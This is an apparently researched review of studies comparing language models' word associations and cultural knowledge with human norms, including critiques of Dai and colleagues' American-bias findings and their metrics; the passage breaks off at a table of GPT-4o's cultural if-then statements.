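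Liu and colleagues used this measure on lists that models wrote in reply to a prompt. Against American responses, the Llama model scored 0.75 at *K* = 5, meaning that almost four of its first five words were among the five strongest human responses. It scored only 0.30 at *K* = 40, so agreement was much weaker further down the lists, where chance also has more influence on the human order.

*Recall@K* measures how much of the human list the model covers. If the list has *N* responses,

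recall@*K* = (how many of the *N* human responses are in the model's top *K*) ÷ *N*

Recall gives the same credit for a response that many people gave as for one that few people gave. Dai and colleagues therefore proposed *position-weighted recall*, or PWR@K, in which the strongest human response has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on:

PWR@*K* = (total weight of the human responses in the model's top *K*) ÷ (total weight of all *N* human responses)

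They also checked their results with *discounted cumulative gain*, or DCG@K, a measure from research on search engines. It goes down the model's list and gives each word a relevance score. A word that ranks *r*th among the human responses has a relevance of (*N* − *r* + 1) ÷ *N*, and a word that nobody gave has a relevance of zero. The relevance counts for less the lower the word is on the model's list:

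DCG@*K* = sum, over positions *i* from 1 to *K*, of (relevance of the word at position *i*) ÷ log₂(*i* + 1)

Suppose that people's responses to *red* are, from strongest to weakest, *blue*, *blood*, *anger* and *stop*. The PWR weights are then 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which add up to 2.08, and the relevance scores are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Three imaginary models have these top threes:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
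| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top three | blue, green, anger | anger, green, blue | anger, stop, green |
| Precision@3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Recall@3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWR@3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| DCG@3 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Models A and B both include *blue* and *anger*, so the PWR of each is (1 + 0.33) ÷ 2.08 = 0.64. For DCG, the divisors at the three positions are 1, 1.58 and 2. Model A gets 1 ÷ 1 for *blue* in first place and 0.5 ÷ 2 for *anger* in third, a total of 1.25. Model B gets 0.5 ÷ 1 for *anger* and 1 ÷ 2 for *blue*, a total of 1.00.

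PWR therefore ignores the order of words within the model's top *K*, while DCG is higher when the model puts the strongest human responses first. Calculating PWR for several values of *K* recovers some information about the order. At *K* = 1, for example, Model A would get credit for *blue* and Model B would not. Dai and colleagues report results for *K* = 3, 5, 10 and 20.

Scores at different values of *K* are not directly comparable. Dai and colleagues shortened the human lists so that they were equally long across groups, averaging about 14 responses per cue. Against 14 responses, a perfect top three gets a PWR of only 56%, while a perfect top 20 gets 100%. Some of the rise in PWR from *K* = 3 to *K* = 20 therefore comes from the higher maximum score.

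DCG has no fixed maximum, and in the example the best possible score is 1.72. It can never fall as *K* grows, because each further position adds zero or more. In Dai and colleagues' table, however, Llama's DCG against British responses falls from 1.35 at *K* = 10 to 0.68 at *K* = 20, so the figures in that row are probably in the wrong order.

Neither PWR nor DCG depends on how much stronger one response is than the next. In Kent and Rosanoff's norms for *health*, *sickness* is only slightly more common than *strength*. PWR would give *sickness* twice the weight of *strength*, and would do the same if 60% of people had answered *sickness* and 1% *strength*.

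A score also means little unless we know what random guessing would achieve, which depends on the candidate list. If the list for a cue contained only the responses of the three English-speaking groups in Dai and colleagues' study, it would have at most about 42 words, and 20 words picked at random would reach an average PWR of at least 48%. Llama reached 43% against American responses before extra training, so the real lists were probably longer. If the same list contains all the groups' responses, comparisons between groups may still be informative even when the absolute scores are hard to interpret.

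### How human the sampled answers are

Rodriguez and colleagues examined whether a model's replies vary as people's do, which the ranking measures don't show. They used 490 SWOW cues and the same prompt as the LLM World of Words. They prompted each model (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B) 100 times per cue at each of four temperatures, and analysed only the first of the three responses.

For the cue *beach*, 100 people gave 30 different first responses, and 47% of the people said *sand*. At temperature 1, Mistral gave 17 different responses, Llama gave 4, and Qwen gave only 1. *Sand* made up 49% of Mistral's responses, 31% of Llama's and 100% of Qwen's. For this cue, Mistral gave *sand* about as often as people did, but it gave just over half as many different responses.

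Rodriguez and colleagues measured two properties separately. *Variability* is the number of different first responses to a cue. *Typicality* is how common the model's responses are among people, and its calculation starts from human associative strength:

standardised strength of a response = (its strength − the average strength of all the different human responses to the cue) ÷ (the standard deviation of those strengths)

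A response that people never gave has a strength of zero. A model's typicality for a cue is the average standardised strength of its 100 responses, so a response it gives 50 times counts 50 times.

Suppose people gave five responses to a cue, with strengths of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The average is 20% and the standard deviation is about 15.5 points, so the strongest response has a standardised strength of (50 − 20) ÷ 15.5, or about 1.9. A model that always gives this response has a typicality of about 1.9. The people have a typicality of only about 0.8, because half of them gave weaker responses. A model can therefore score higher than people do, so a higher score does not always mean that its responses are more like people's.

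In the experiment, people gave an average of 38.4 different responses per cue, with a typicality of 1.67. The table gives each model's variability, with its typicality in brackets.

| Temperature | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2.9 (1.62) | 1.5 (2.07) | 1.1 (2.60) |
| 1 | 14.5 (1.50) | 6.8 (1.81) | 1.4 (2.56) |
| 1.5 | 24.6 (0.97) | 16.5 (1.41) | 1.8 (2.52) |
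| 2 | 33.8 (0.63) | 27.5 (1.00) | 2.6 (2.47) |

None of the settings matched people on both typicality and variability. At a temperature of 0.3, Mistral's typicality was almost the same as people's, but it gave only about three different responses per cue. At a temperature of 2, it came close to human variability, but people rarely or never gave many of its additional responses. Raising the temperature makes improbable words more likely, but these are often not the words that a minority of people would choose.

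Qwen's responses barely changed with temperature. Even at a temperature of 2, it gave fewer than three different responses per cue, because its most probable response was much more probable than the others. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that it behaves like a single "prototypical" person who nearly always gives the most common response. That description doesn't fit every cue, since Qwen's typicality varied far more between cues than people's did, and for some cues it gave responses that few people gave.

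They suggest that larger models tend to behave this way. Qwen was the largest of the three, but it also came from a different company, was trained differently and ran in a compressed version, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from those differences. The experiment also included no base models, so it can't show whether instruction tuning causes some of the uniformity.

The models resembled people more in the kinds of words they chose. Both people and models tended to answer abstract cues with more concrete words, and rare cues with more common ones. Temperature had almost no effect on these tendencies. A model's responses can therefore resemble human responses in general but still have the wrong distribution for a particular cue.

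### Larger models and descriptions of people

Xiao and colleagues tested two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on nearly all the SWOW cues. To try to make the replies vary as a population's would, they described one of the native English speakers in SWOW in each prompt, giving the person's age, sex, education, dialect and location. One prompt began, "You are 33 years old. You are a female", and added that the person had grown up in Australia. For the cue *although*, the responses were *but*, *however* and *yet*. The researchers ran more than a million such prompts per model, each in a new chat so that earlier cues could not affect the replies.

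They measured variety with *entropy*, which is zero when everyone gives the same response and rises by one each time the number of equally common responses doubles. Both models' entropy was about 2.9 lower than people's, which is the difference between, say, 22 equally common responses and three. The temperature was 1 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama, and the lower temperature would have reduced Llama's variety somewhat. But GPT-4o's responses were almost as uniform at the higher temperature, even though the prompts described thousands of different people.

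The descriptions had some effect, but it was smaller than the differences between real people. Among people, those with a bachelor's degree gave more varied responses than those who had only finished high school, by 0.31 on the entropy scale. The difference was 0.05 for GPT-4o, and Llama showed no reliable difference. The models came closer to the human pattern for differences between men and women. Xiao and colleagues caution that such short descriptions may be too weak to bring out what a model has learned about a group. Their prompts named a location, but they report no comparison between countries, so the results don't show whether naming a culture would work better.

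The models' most common responses also differed from people's. Xiao and colleagues listed the 100 most frequent responses across all cues for people and for each model. GPT-4o's list shared 54 words with the human list, and Llama's shared 43. *Water* and *money* were prominent on all the lists, but *sex* was more prominent among people and *computer* among the models. The researchers suggest that companies' restrictions on vulgar output explain part of this difference. If so, a model may have learned some of the associations missing from its responses, but later training discourages it from writing them.

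On another measure, GPT-4o's associations did about as well as people's. Xiao and colleagues built networks from the associations, used chains of links to calculate how related any two words are, and compared the results with people's direct ratings of word similarity. On one standard set of word pairs, the correlation was 0.80 for the human network, 0.79 for GPT-4o's and 0.77 for Llama's. A network can evidently capture which words are related without reproducing how many people give each response. A good relatedness score is therefore weak evidence that a model reproduces a culture's associations, since cultural differences often lie in how common a response is.

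### Emotional words and colours

There is less evidence for languages other than English. In *The truth is no diaper* (2025), Vintar and Javoršek tested 20 positive and 20 negative Slovene words on Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GaMS-9B, a model with additional training in Slovene. They asked each model for three associations per word and compared these with the Slovene responses in SWOW. The overlap was 23% for Claude, 18% for Llama and 14% for GaMS. The overlap between people is typically no higher than 40%, so these figures are better than they look. GaMS was no closer to Slovene speakers than the other two models, despite its additional training in Slovene.

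The models kept closer to the meaning and grammar of the cue than Slovene speakers did. For *dangerous*, the speakers gave *man* and *dog*, while the models typically gave answers such as *risky* and *hazardous*. One person answered *truth* with "no diaper", a joke that works because the Slovene words for *truth* and *diaper* rhyme. The models gave few surprising answers, though Claude answered *defeat* with an invented word meaning "non-victory".

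The models' responses to negative words were also more negative than people's. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), people's responses averaged 0.37, Llama's and Claude's 0.29, and GaMS's 0.25. Vintar and Javoršek's explanation is that people often respond with an opposite, which the models almost never did. Someone who answers *death* with *life* raises the average without feeling any differently about death. The researchers consider 40 cues too few for general conclusions, but the example shows how a difference in response style can look like a difference in attitude.

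*Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) compared 12,369 Japanese people with OpenAI models released between 2022 and 2024. Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara showed participants 17 colours and had them choose from ten words in each of eight categories, rather than associate freely. The options for taste, for example, included *sweet*, *sour* and *bitter*. Each model answered every question 100 times in Japanese, with the options randomly reordered each time.

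Newer models more often chose the word that most people had chosen. The oldest, a GPT-3 model, scored close to the 10% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o reached a median of about 50% when it received the colours as images. GPT-4o did well on words for rhythm and landscape but poorly on words for emotions. These models are far out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

The newer models also gave less varied answers, and all but the oldest usually varied less than people. This resembles the pattern in Qwen, but the evidence is weaker. Fukushima and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so each model always chose its most probable option, and its answers varied mainly because the order of the options changed. The newer models may just be less sensitive to that order, rather than having more concentrated probabilities.

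### Comparing one typical respondent with a population

If a model always gives the most common response, its replies contain little information about which culture it resembles. Suppose *blue* is the most common response to *red* in both the United States and Britain, while *stop* is more common among Americans and *anger* among Britons. A model that answers *blue* 100 times out of 100 matches both groups equally well, because it never gives the less common responses that distinguish them.

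Human data suggest the same difficulty, since the most frequent responses in Garimella and colleagues' survey did little to distinguish Indians from Americans. If a model answers like one typical person, the test therefore works best with cues whose most common response differs between countries.

Prompting the model 100 more times doesn't solve the problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same probabilities, whereas 100 more people would add associations from their own experiences. If *sand* has a probability of 99.9% after *beach*, only about one reply in a thousand will be a different word. A higher temperature produces a wider range of words, but it also made Mistral's and Llama's responses less typical of people.

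Candidate scoring can avoid this problem because it ranks even words that the model would almost never write. If a model ranks *anger* above *stop*, that is some evidence of a British association, even if both are improbable. But the ranking discards the size of the probabilities. If one model gave *blue* a probability of 99% and another gave it 20%, both would get the same PWR and DCG as long as they ranked all the candidates in the same order. A high score therefore shows that a model ranks a group's responses near the top, but its actual replies could still be far more uniform than the group's.

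## Are models' word associations American-centred?

The main evidence for an American lean comes from Dai and colleagues, who gave the candidate-scoring test to two small models from 2024. They compared the models' rankings with the responses of people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and China, and reported "significant bias toward Western (notably American) schemas".

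That conclusion could mean several things. A model's English associations might resemble those of Americans more than those of other English speakers. A model might reproduce English speakers' associations better than Chinese speakers'. Or it might answer a Chinese cue with what an American would say, which is probably what most people mean by "American-centred". Dai and colleagues did not test the third claim, and the evidence for the other two differs between the two models.

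### The four-group comparison

The human responses came from the English and Mandarin norms of the Small World of Words (SWOW). To match cues across the two languages, Dai and colleagues used the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, which lists words for the same concepts in many languages. If it listed several words for a concept, they kept only the first. This left 881 cues that all four groups had answered. The dictionary sorts its concepts into 22 chapters, such as animals, kinship and law, and they used these chapters as semantic classes.

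For each cue, they then cut all four lists to the length of the shortest, keeping each group's strongest responses, about 14 on average.

The models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They completed a sentence that named no culture, in English for the three English-speaking groups and in Chinese for China. Dai and colleagues set aside 30% of the cues for testing because they also trained versions of the models on the rest. Their table includes both trained and untrained models, so the scores presumably come from that 30%, or about 264 cues.

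The table shows the untrained models' position-weighted recall (PWR@K), the share of the human responses that appear in a model's top *K*, with stronger responses weighted more.

| Group | Llama, *K* = 3 | Llama, *K* = 20 | Qwen, *K* = 3 | Qwen, *K* = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 12.4% | 42.5% | 15.2% | 35.9% |
| United Kingdom | 10.7% | 35.9% | 12.4% | 30.0% |
| Oceania | 9.5% | 33.7% | 11.9% | 28.4% |
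| China | 7.3% | 24.0% | 8.6% | 24.1% |

The order is the same at *K* = 5 and *K* = 10, so both models score highest for the United States and lowest for China at every setting. At *K* = 20, Llama's American score is 1.8 times its Chinese score, and Qwen's is 1.5 times. Both models score nearly a fifth higher for Americans than for the British. The British lead over Oceania is much smaller. The table has no margins of error.

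At *K* = 20, Alibaba's Qwen is only level with Meta's model on Chinese associations, which is odd because a model from Alibaba might be expected to do much better.

### Differences between classes of words

Dai and colleagues also scored the 22 classes separately. They found that the untrained models differed notably in two classes, cognition and values, where Qwen was closer to Chinese responses and Llama to those of English speakers. They show the results in a chart without numbers, so it is hard to tell how large the differences are or whether Qwen's Chinese score in these classes was higher than its American one.

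The classes are also small. The table shows six of them, with the number of test cues if 30% of each class was set aside.

| Class | Example cues | All cues | Test cues (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The body | blind, wound, dream | 92 | 28 |
| Animals | bee, ant, fox | 65 | 20 |
| Emotion and values | joyful, love, hate | 42 | 13 |
| Cognition | know, learn, pupil | 38 | 11 |
| Law | court, accuse, steal | 16 | 5 |
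| Religion and belief | bless, heaven, ghost | 11 | 3 |

Religion has only three test cues, so one unusual cue could change the result. The classes for cognition and values are larger, but a dozen cues is still a small number. Dai and colleagues describe Qwen's "value orientations" as closer to Chinese culture, which is a strong claim to base on responses to words like *joyful*. A model can rank Chinese people's responses to *love* well without reflecting their views on marriage or family.

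### A different metric changes Qwen's order

In an appendix, Dai and colleagues rescored the models with discounted cumulative gain (DCG@K), which also rewards a model for placing strong human responses near the top of its own list. They conclude that the two metrics are consistent. That is true of Llama, but Qwen's order changes:

| Group | *K* = 3 | *K* = 5 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
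| United States | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| United Kingdom | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Oceania | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| China | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 1.58 |

China is now ahead of the United Kingdom and Oceania at every *K*, and ahead of the United States at *K* = 10 and *K* = 20. The difference between the United Kingdom and Oceania has disappeared.

The two metrics can disagree because they give different weight to middling responses. For a cue with 14 human responses, PWR gives the seventh strongest one seventh of the weight of the strongest, while DCG gives it more than half. If one model finds only the two strongest responses and ranks them first and second, and another misses the three strongest but lists the next four, in order, at the top, the first model scores higher on PWR and the second scores higher on DCG.

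| | Finds responses 1 and 2 | Finds responses 4 to 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PWR@20 | 46% | 23% |
| DCG@20 | 1.59 | 1.80 |

Qwen's Chinese scores would fit this pattern if the model often missed the most common Chinese responses but found many of the less common ones. Dai and colleagues don't publish the rankings that would confirm this.

PWR's weights probably match people's responses more closely than DCG's do. In Garimella and colleagues' survey, the third most frequent response to an older cue was on average about 0.3 times as common as the most frequent. PWR gives the third response a weight of 0.33, while DCG, with 14 responses, gives it 0.86. But neither metric uses the actual response frequencies, and a conclusion about a model's culture shouldn't depend on which of two reasonable formulas a researcher picks.

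### Errors in the DCG table

The DCG table also appears to contain errors, as the figures in Llama's British row are out of order. Moving the last one to the front gives 0.68, 0.94, 1.18 and 1.35, and the same change fixes the British row of every other version of Llama in the table. With this correction, Llama's scores at *K* = 20 are 1.78 for the United States, 1.35 for the United Kingdom, 1.33 for Oceania and 1.16 for China, the same order as under PWR.

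A more serious problem is that one set of Qwen's DCG scores is probably under the wrong name. The table also covers SimLLMCultureDist, a method that trains a model to predict how people in different countries answer surveys. Of its 16 DCG scores for Qwen, 15 are identical to untrained Qwen's and the other differs by 0.01. The two versions differ widely under PWR, where the survey-trained one scores 35% for China at *K* = 20 and the untrained one 24%. If the duplicated scores belong to the survey-trained version, the table has no DCG result for untrained Qwen.

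The row of averages is also wrong. It gives untrained Qwen 0.86 at *K* = 3, although none of the four groups scored above 0.82.

The reversal may still be real. Every version of Qwen in the table has a higher DCG@20 for China than for the United States, while every version of Llama scores lower for China. But all the other versions had either extra training or a prompt that named the culture, so they are only indirect evidence about Qwen without either. To check, someone would need to recalculate the scores from the models' rankings.

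### Small samples can lower a group's score

Even where the metrics agree, sample size could also explain the order of the three English-speaking groups, because they rank in the same order by number of respondents. Dai and colleagues count 51,700 American respondents, 8,097 British, 7,309 from Oceania and 32,406 Chinese. These totals add up the counts for the 22 classes, so they may include a person more than once. Divided by 881 cues, they come to roughly 59 Americans, 9 Britons, 8 people from Oceania and 37 Chinese people per cue.

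A small sample gives a noisier list, which usually lowers the score of a model that knows the group's associations well. Imagine two countries whose people associate exactly the same words with *red*: 30% answer *blue*, 20% *blood* and 10% *anger*, and the others give a wide range of rarer words. A model has learned these associations perfectly, so its top three words are *blue*, *blood* and *anger*. Researchers ask 60 people in one country and eight in the other for a single response, and keep the five strongest:

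| Rank | Sample of 60 | Sample of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | blue (18 people) | blood (3 people) |
| 2 | blood (12) | blue (2) |
| 3 | anger (6) | ginger (1) |
| 4 | stop (4) | scarf (1) |
| 5 | rose (3) | camera (1) |
| Model's PWR@3 | 80% | 66% |

The model's apparent bias towards the first country comes entirely from sampling. A small sample can easily miss a common word. If 10% of a population would give a word, a sample of eight people has a 43% chance of missing it, compared with 0.2% for a sample of 59.

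The published responses to *red* look much like the smaller sample. Oceania's list includes *ginger*, *freckles*, *Jamie*, *Scotland*, *camera* and *ribbon*. The first few could easily have come from one or two people thinking about red hair. Dai and colleagues present *bureaucracy* as an Australian association, but with about eight respondents per cue, it may also have come from a single person.

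Shortening the lists to the same length doesn't make them equally reliable. Fifty-nine Americans can give up to 177 responses to a cue, so the 14 strongest are mostly words that several people gave. Eight people can give at most 24 responses, so their top 14 may include nearly everything they said. Aeschbach and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of languages by using 55 people for every cue.

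The sizes of the gaps also fit the sampling explanation. The American sample is more than six times as large as the British one, which is only 11% larger than Oceania's. Llama's PWR@20 falls by 6.6 points from the United States to the United Kingdom, but by only about two points from there to Oceania. After Dai and colleagues trained Llama on each group's own responses, it scored 80% for Americans and 59% for Oceania on new cues, a wider gap than before training. If an American lean were the only cause of the original gap, this training should have narrowed it. This result is suggestive, not conclusive, because the training data for Oceania were thinner too.

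Models may still favour American associations. Americans write a large share of the English text on the web, so it would be surprising if models had learned British and American associations equally well. Researchers could test this with the existing data by repeatedly drawing eight or nine Americans at random for each cue and scoring the model against their responses. If the American scores stayed above the British one, sample size could not be the whole explanation.

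In seven semantic classes, including time, quantity and cognition, Oceania had more respondents than the United Kingdom. If sample size determines the order, Oceania should tend to score higher than the United Kingdom there.

Sample size cannot explain why China scores below the United Kingdom under PWR, because China had about four times as many respondents. It could explain part of the gap between China and the United States.

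### The Chinese test is not the same test

The model completes the same sentence for all three English-speaking groups. If the candidate words are also the same, the researchers compare a single model ranking with three human lists, so any difference in score must come from the lists. For China, the sentence, cue and candidates are in Chinese, so the score also depends on how well the model handles that language.

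Scores also depend on the length of the candidate list, which Dai and colleagues don't give for either language. Twenty words picked at random would average a PWR@20 of 20% with 100 candidates but only 10% with 200, so the Chinese test was harder if its lists were longer.

They also filtered the responses differently in the two languages, removing English responses of more than one word but keeping Chinese responses of up to four characters. Many Chinese idioms have four characters, so the Chinese lists could include set phrases whose English equivalents would have been removed. The scoring formula may also behave differently in Chinese, because it can overrate a word that shares a token with a more likely one. For example, the Chinese words for *red flag* and *red packet* both begin with the character for *red*. If a model treats each character as a token, such overlaps could distort the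 ranking.

A low Chinese score also doesn't show which words the model ranked highly instead. They might be Chinese translations of American responses, sensible Chinese words that few respondents gave, or words with little connection to the cue. Only the first would show that the model gives American associations in Chinese. A fairly simple test would be to add Chinese translations of the American responses to the candidates and see whether the model ranks them above Chinese people's responses.

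### What the translated control shows

Because language might explain the low Chinese scores, Dai and colleagues reran the Chinese test in English. They translated the Chinese responses with bilingual dictionaries, used a translation program for words the dictionaries lacked, and gave the models the English sentence.

| Model and language of the test | PWR@3 | PWR@5 | PWR@10 | PWR@20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
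| Llama, Chinese | 7.3% | 11.0% | 18.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama, English | 5.5% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 8.6% | 11.7% | 17.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen, English | 5.6% | 7.2% | 10.3% | 15.3% |

The scores fell when the models were tested in English, and Dai and colleagues conclude that culture rather than language explains the main results. They reason that if the models did poorly on the Chinese norms only because they are worse at Chinese, switching to English should have raised the scores. The control does count against that simple explanation.

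But translation itself can lower a score. A model might know the Chinese idiom that links *green* with *hat* and rank the word for hat highly in Chinese, but not rank *hat* highly after an English sentence about green. A dictionary translation can also have the wrong sense, or be an English word that few people use. Translation problems could therefore partly offset the benefit of a model's better English, and the control measures only the combined effect.

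The results also suggest that language strongly affects scores, at least for Qwen. Its PWR@20 for the same people's associations fell by almost nine points when the language changed, more than the six-point gap between its American and British scores. Llama's PWR hardly changed at *K* = 20 but fell by a quarter at *K* = 3. There is no equivalent control for DCG, the metric on which Qwen does best in Chinese.

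A fuller test would also score the American responses in Chinese. If those scores fell about as much as the Chinese ones did in English, the drop would mostly reflect translation and the mismatch between language and norms. Researchers could avoid translating responses by surveying both groups in one language, as Garimella and colleagues did in India and the United States. But an English survey in China would reach only people comfortable in English, whose associations may differ from those of other Chinese people.

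### The choice of cues

The 881 cues are a small, non-random subset of the more than 12,000 in the English norms. Each cue had to name a concept in the dictionary series and appear in both sets of norms, which favours basic vocabulary such as *flame*, *fox*, *brick* and *summer*. People everywhere are familiar with most of these things, so a test using them could easily miss larger differences in associations with particular foods, festivals or institutions.

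Comparisons between cultures cannot include words that only one of them uses. The National University of Singapore's *What is the Value of Human Word Associations in the Time of Generative Language Models?* (2025) reports that a group there is collecting associations for words unique to Singapore English. Those words would still be a demanding test of a model's knowledge beyond American and British English.

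Matching cues by translation also introduces ambiguity. *Court* is in the law class, but English speakers may think of tennis, and *pupil* can mean part of the eye. Chinese often has separate words for such meanings. An ambiguous cue splits people's responses, and the model's probabilities, between unrelated topics, which could make some cues harder in English than in Chinese. That would lower the English scores, so it would not explain the low Chinese ones.

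The English lists have smaller flaws. The published British responses to *red* include both *yellow* and *Yellow*, so one word takes up two places. They also include *color*, because the SWOW researchers converted British spellings to American ones. The conversion applies to all three English-speaking groups and probably matters little here, but it removes one of the more obvious differences between them.

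### What holds for each model

Llama's score is highest for the United States and lowest for China on both metrics and, once the misprinted row is corrected, at every *K*. Llama is therefore better at ranking Americans' responses in English than Chinese people's responses in Chinese, at least for these basic words. It is still unknown how much of this difference is due to culture and how much to Llama's weaker Chinese or a harder set of candidates.

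For Qwen, the same contrast depends on the metric. PWR favours the United States, but DCG favours China at the larger values of *K*. The DCG figures may belong to a different version of the model. Liu and colleagues' results are closer to the DCG result. Before any training on associations, their Llama model fitted American norms better and their Qwen model fitted Chinese norms better. Describing both models as American-centred is therefore too strong.

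Both models fit the American responses better than the British ones on every metric. This is the most direct evidence of a specifically American lean, because both groups responded in English, but the much larger American sample could have produced some or all of the difference. The models' better fit to British responses than to those from Oceania is too small and inconsistent to support any conclusion.

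### Larger models and other languages

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-group comparison with a larger or more recent model. Xiao et al. and Rodriguez et al. tested larger models, but only on the English norms and without comparing countries, so their results don't show whether an American lean grows or shrinks as models improve.

For leading commercial models, researchers would usually have to rely on repeated sampling. If a model nearly always gives the same response, as the larger Qwen did, sampling shows little about which country its associations are closer to.

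Vintar and Javoršek provide some indirect evidence from Slovene. If models simply translated a shared set of American associations, their Slovene responses should resemble one another more than they resemble those of Slovene speakers. But two of the three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, overlapped most with Slovene speakers. Claude's responses overlapped by 23% with people's, but by only 14% with Llama's and 18% with those of GaMS, the model with extra Slovene training. GaMS's responses overlapped more with Claude's than with people's. The study covered only 40 emotional words and included no American responses, so it can't rule out an American bias, but it gives no sign of a strong common default.

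The newer SWOW norms would allow a broader test. Using equal samples in each language, as Aeschbach and colleagues did, would remove differences in sample size but not in language. The German norms could also show whether models favour the largest country where a language is spoken. People who named the German of Switzerland or Liechtenstein as their native variety make up nearly 15% of respondents, or about eight of the 55 for each cue. That is as few as in the Oceania group, so researchers would need to draw equally small samples of Germans before comparing the scores.

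## What do models say when they are asked about culture directly?

Researchers can question a model in full sentences instead of giving it single cue words, and this also works with commercial models. They ask it to complete a statement, say what usually happens next in an everyday situation, describe a country's culture or answer a survey.

Such questions can measure three different things. *Associations* are the words and images that come to mind. For example, many Americans think of *stop* when they see the word *red*. *Knowledge* is what someone can correctly report about a culture, such as that Chinese families give children money in red envelopes at New Year. *Values* are what someone considers good, important or acceptable. An American can know about red envelopes and still think of *stop*. Similarly, a model that answers a survey as Americans do may be able to report accurately how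 Chinese people answer it.

The choice of countries also limits what a study can show. A model's *default profile* is the culture its answers most resemble when the prompt names none. If the answers are closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's, the default could be specifically American or a Western profile that Americans share with Britons and Germans. Researchers can tell the two apart only by including other Western countries in the comparison, and several studies include none.

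### Completing a statement

The oldest of these probes is a sentence with a missing word for the model to fill in. Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, used it to test whether BERT and RoBERTa had picked up what everyone takes for granted about a kind of thing, such as that bears have claws. Both are early language models that guess a missing word from the text on both sides of it.

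Researchers took lists of properties that people had given for 266 concepts and hid the name of the concept. For "A ___ has fur", the larger RoBERTa model's top guesses were *dog*, *cat* and *fox*. When they added that it was big and had claws, *bear* came second, and after five more clues it came first. They scored each prompt as 1 divided by the rank of the right word, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. The larger RoBERTa averaged 0.23 with one clue, and the four models they tested averaged between 0.5 and 0.85 with ten.

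They also reversed the task, giving the concept and asking for a property, which is closer to an association test. The table compares people's most frequent completions of "a bear has" with RoBERTa's.

| People's responses | Number of people | RoBERTa's responses | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fur | 27 | teeth | 36% |
| claws | 15 | claws | 18% |
| teeth | 11 | eyes | 5% |
| cubs | 7 | ears | 3% |
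| paws | 7 | horns | 2% |

RoBERTa's list is mostly true of bears, but it leaves out the property that people mention most. Weir and colleagues point out that people tend to list what distinguishes a thing from others, while a model only predicts which word is likely to follow.

The wording of the prompt also restricts the answer. For *country*, RoBERTa's most likely completions of "has" included *constitution*, *history* and *culture*. In free association, English speakers also say *farm*, which is an unlikely way to complete "a country has a". A completion test therefore measures something between association and knowledge. Weir and colleagues used one set of English responses and did not compare cultures, so their results are not evidence of an American or Western default.

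In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) compared cultures by giving a completion task to a much newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They asked it in English to finish sentences such as "Death is like ..." with a metaphor associated with the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or with no country named. They ran each of these six versions 20 times for each of five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom) and collected 600 metaphors. They then turned each sentence into a vector and averaged the vectors for each concept and country.

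If the model has an American default, the metaphors it gives when no country is named should be closer to its American metaphors than to its Japanese, Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. In six of 20 comparisons, three of them about death, they were significantly closer to the American ones. In two, they were closer to another country's (Japan's for success and Brazil's for freedom), and in the other 12 there was no significant difference. Chang and colleagues conclude that the default "is frequently not neutral", but the lean towards the United States is patchy.

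The comparison also uses only the model's own metaphors and none from Americans, so the default may resemble the model's idea of America rather than America itself. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found such a difference in ratings of everyday behaviour. When no society was named, models came close to their own picture of American norms but not distinctively close to Americans' survey answers.

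Differences in local imagery could also explain this result. Of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, 17 described a clay pot that shatters so that the air inside rejoins the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. Most of the Chinese ones described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The metaphors for no country had no such local imagery. If the American ones had little either, the two sets would be close without sharing any American idea of death. The study measures associations, but a request for a "culturally grounded" metaphor also draws on knowledge of a country's idioms. The study provides weak evidence for a default, which could be American or Western, since the comparison included no other Western country.

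### Saying what usually happens next

A cultural schema includes expectations about the order of events, such as what follows a marriage proposal. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract such sequences from GPT-4o. They chose 65 everyday topics, including food, weddings and religious holidays, in China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt.

For each topic, they asked the model for if–then statements linking two actions. A simple example is that if people buy groceries, they will want to cook. The link could be a next step, an effect or a precondition, and could concern the person acting or someone else. They then had the model fill in the steps between the two actions and continue the chain, repeating this three times. After removing duplicates, they had 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the countries' own languages.

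Two native speakers per country judged samples of the results. The table shows the average percentage of "yes" answers to three questions: whether a statement is specific to the country, whether it links two real actions correctly, and whether a whole chain makes sense.

| Country | Language of the statements | Specific | Correct | Coherent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England | English | 40% | 97% | 83% |
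| China | English | 81% | 87% | 70% |
| China | Chinese | 59% | 85% | 60% |
| Egypt | English | 57% | 89% | 96% |
| Egypt | Arabic | 13% | 83% | 90% |
| Japan | English | 73% | 88% | 43% |
| Japan | Japanese | 56% | 83% | 64% |
| Indonesia | English | 40% | 81% | 72% |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 42% | 71% | 74% |

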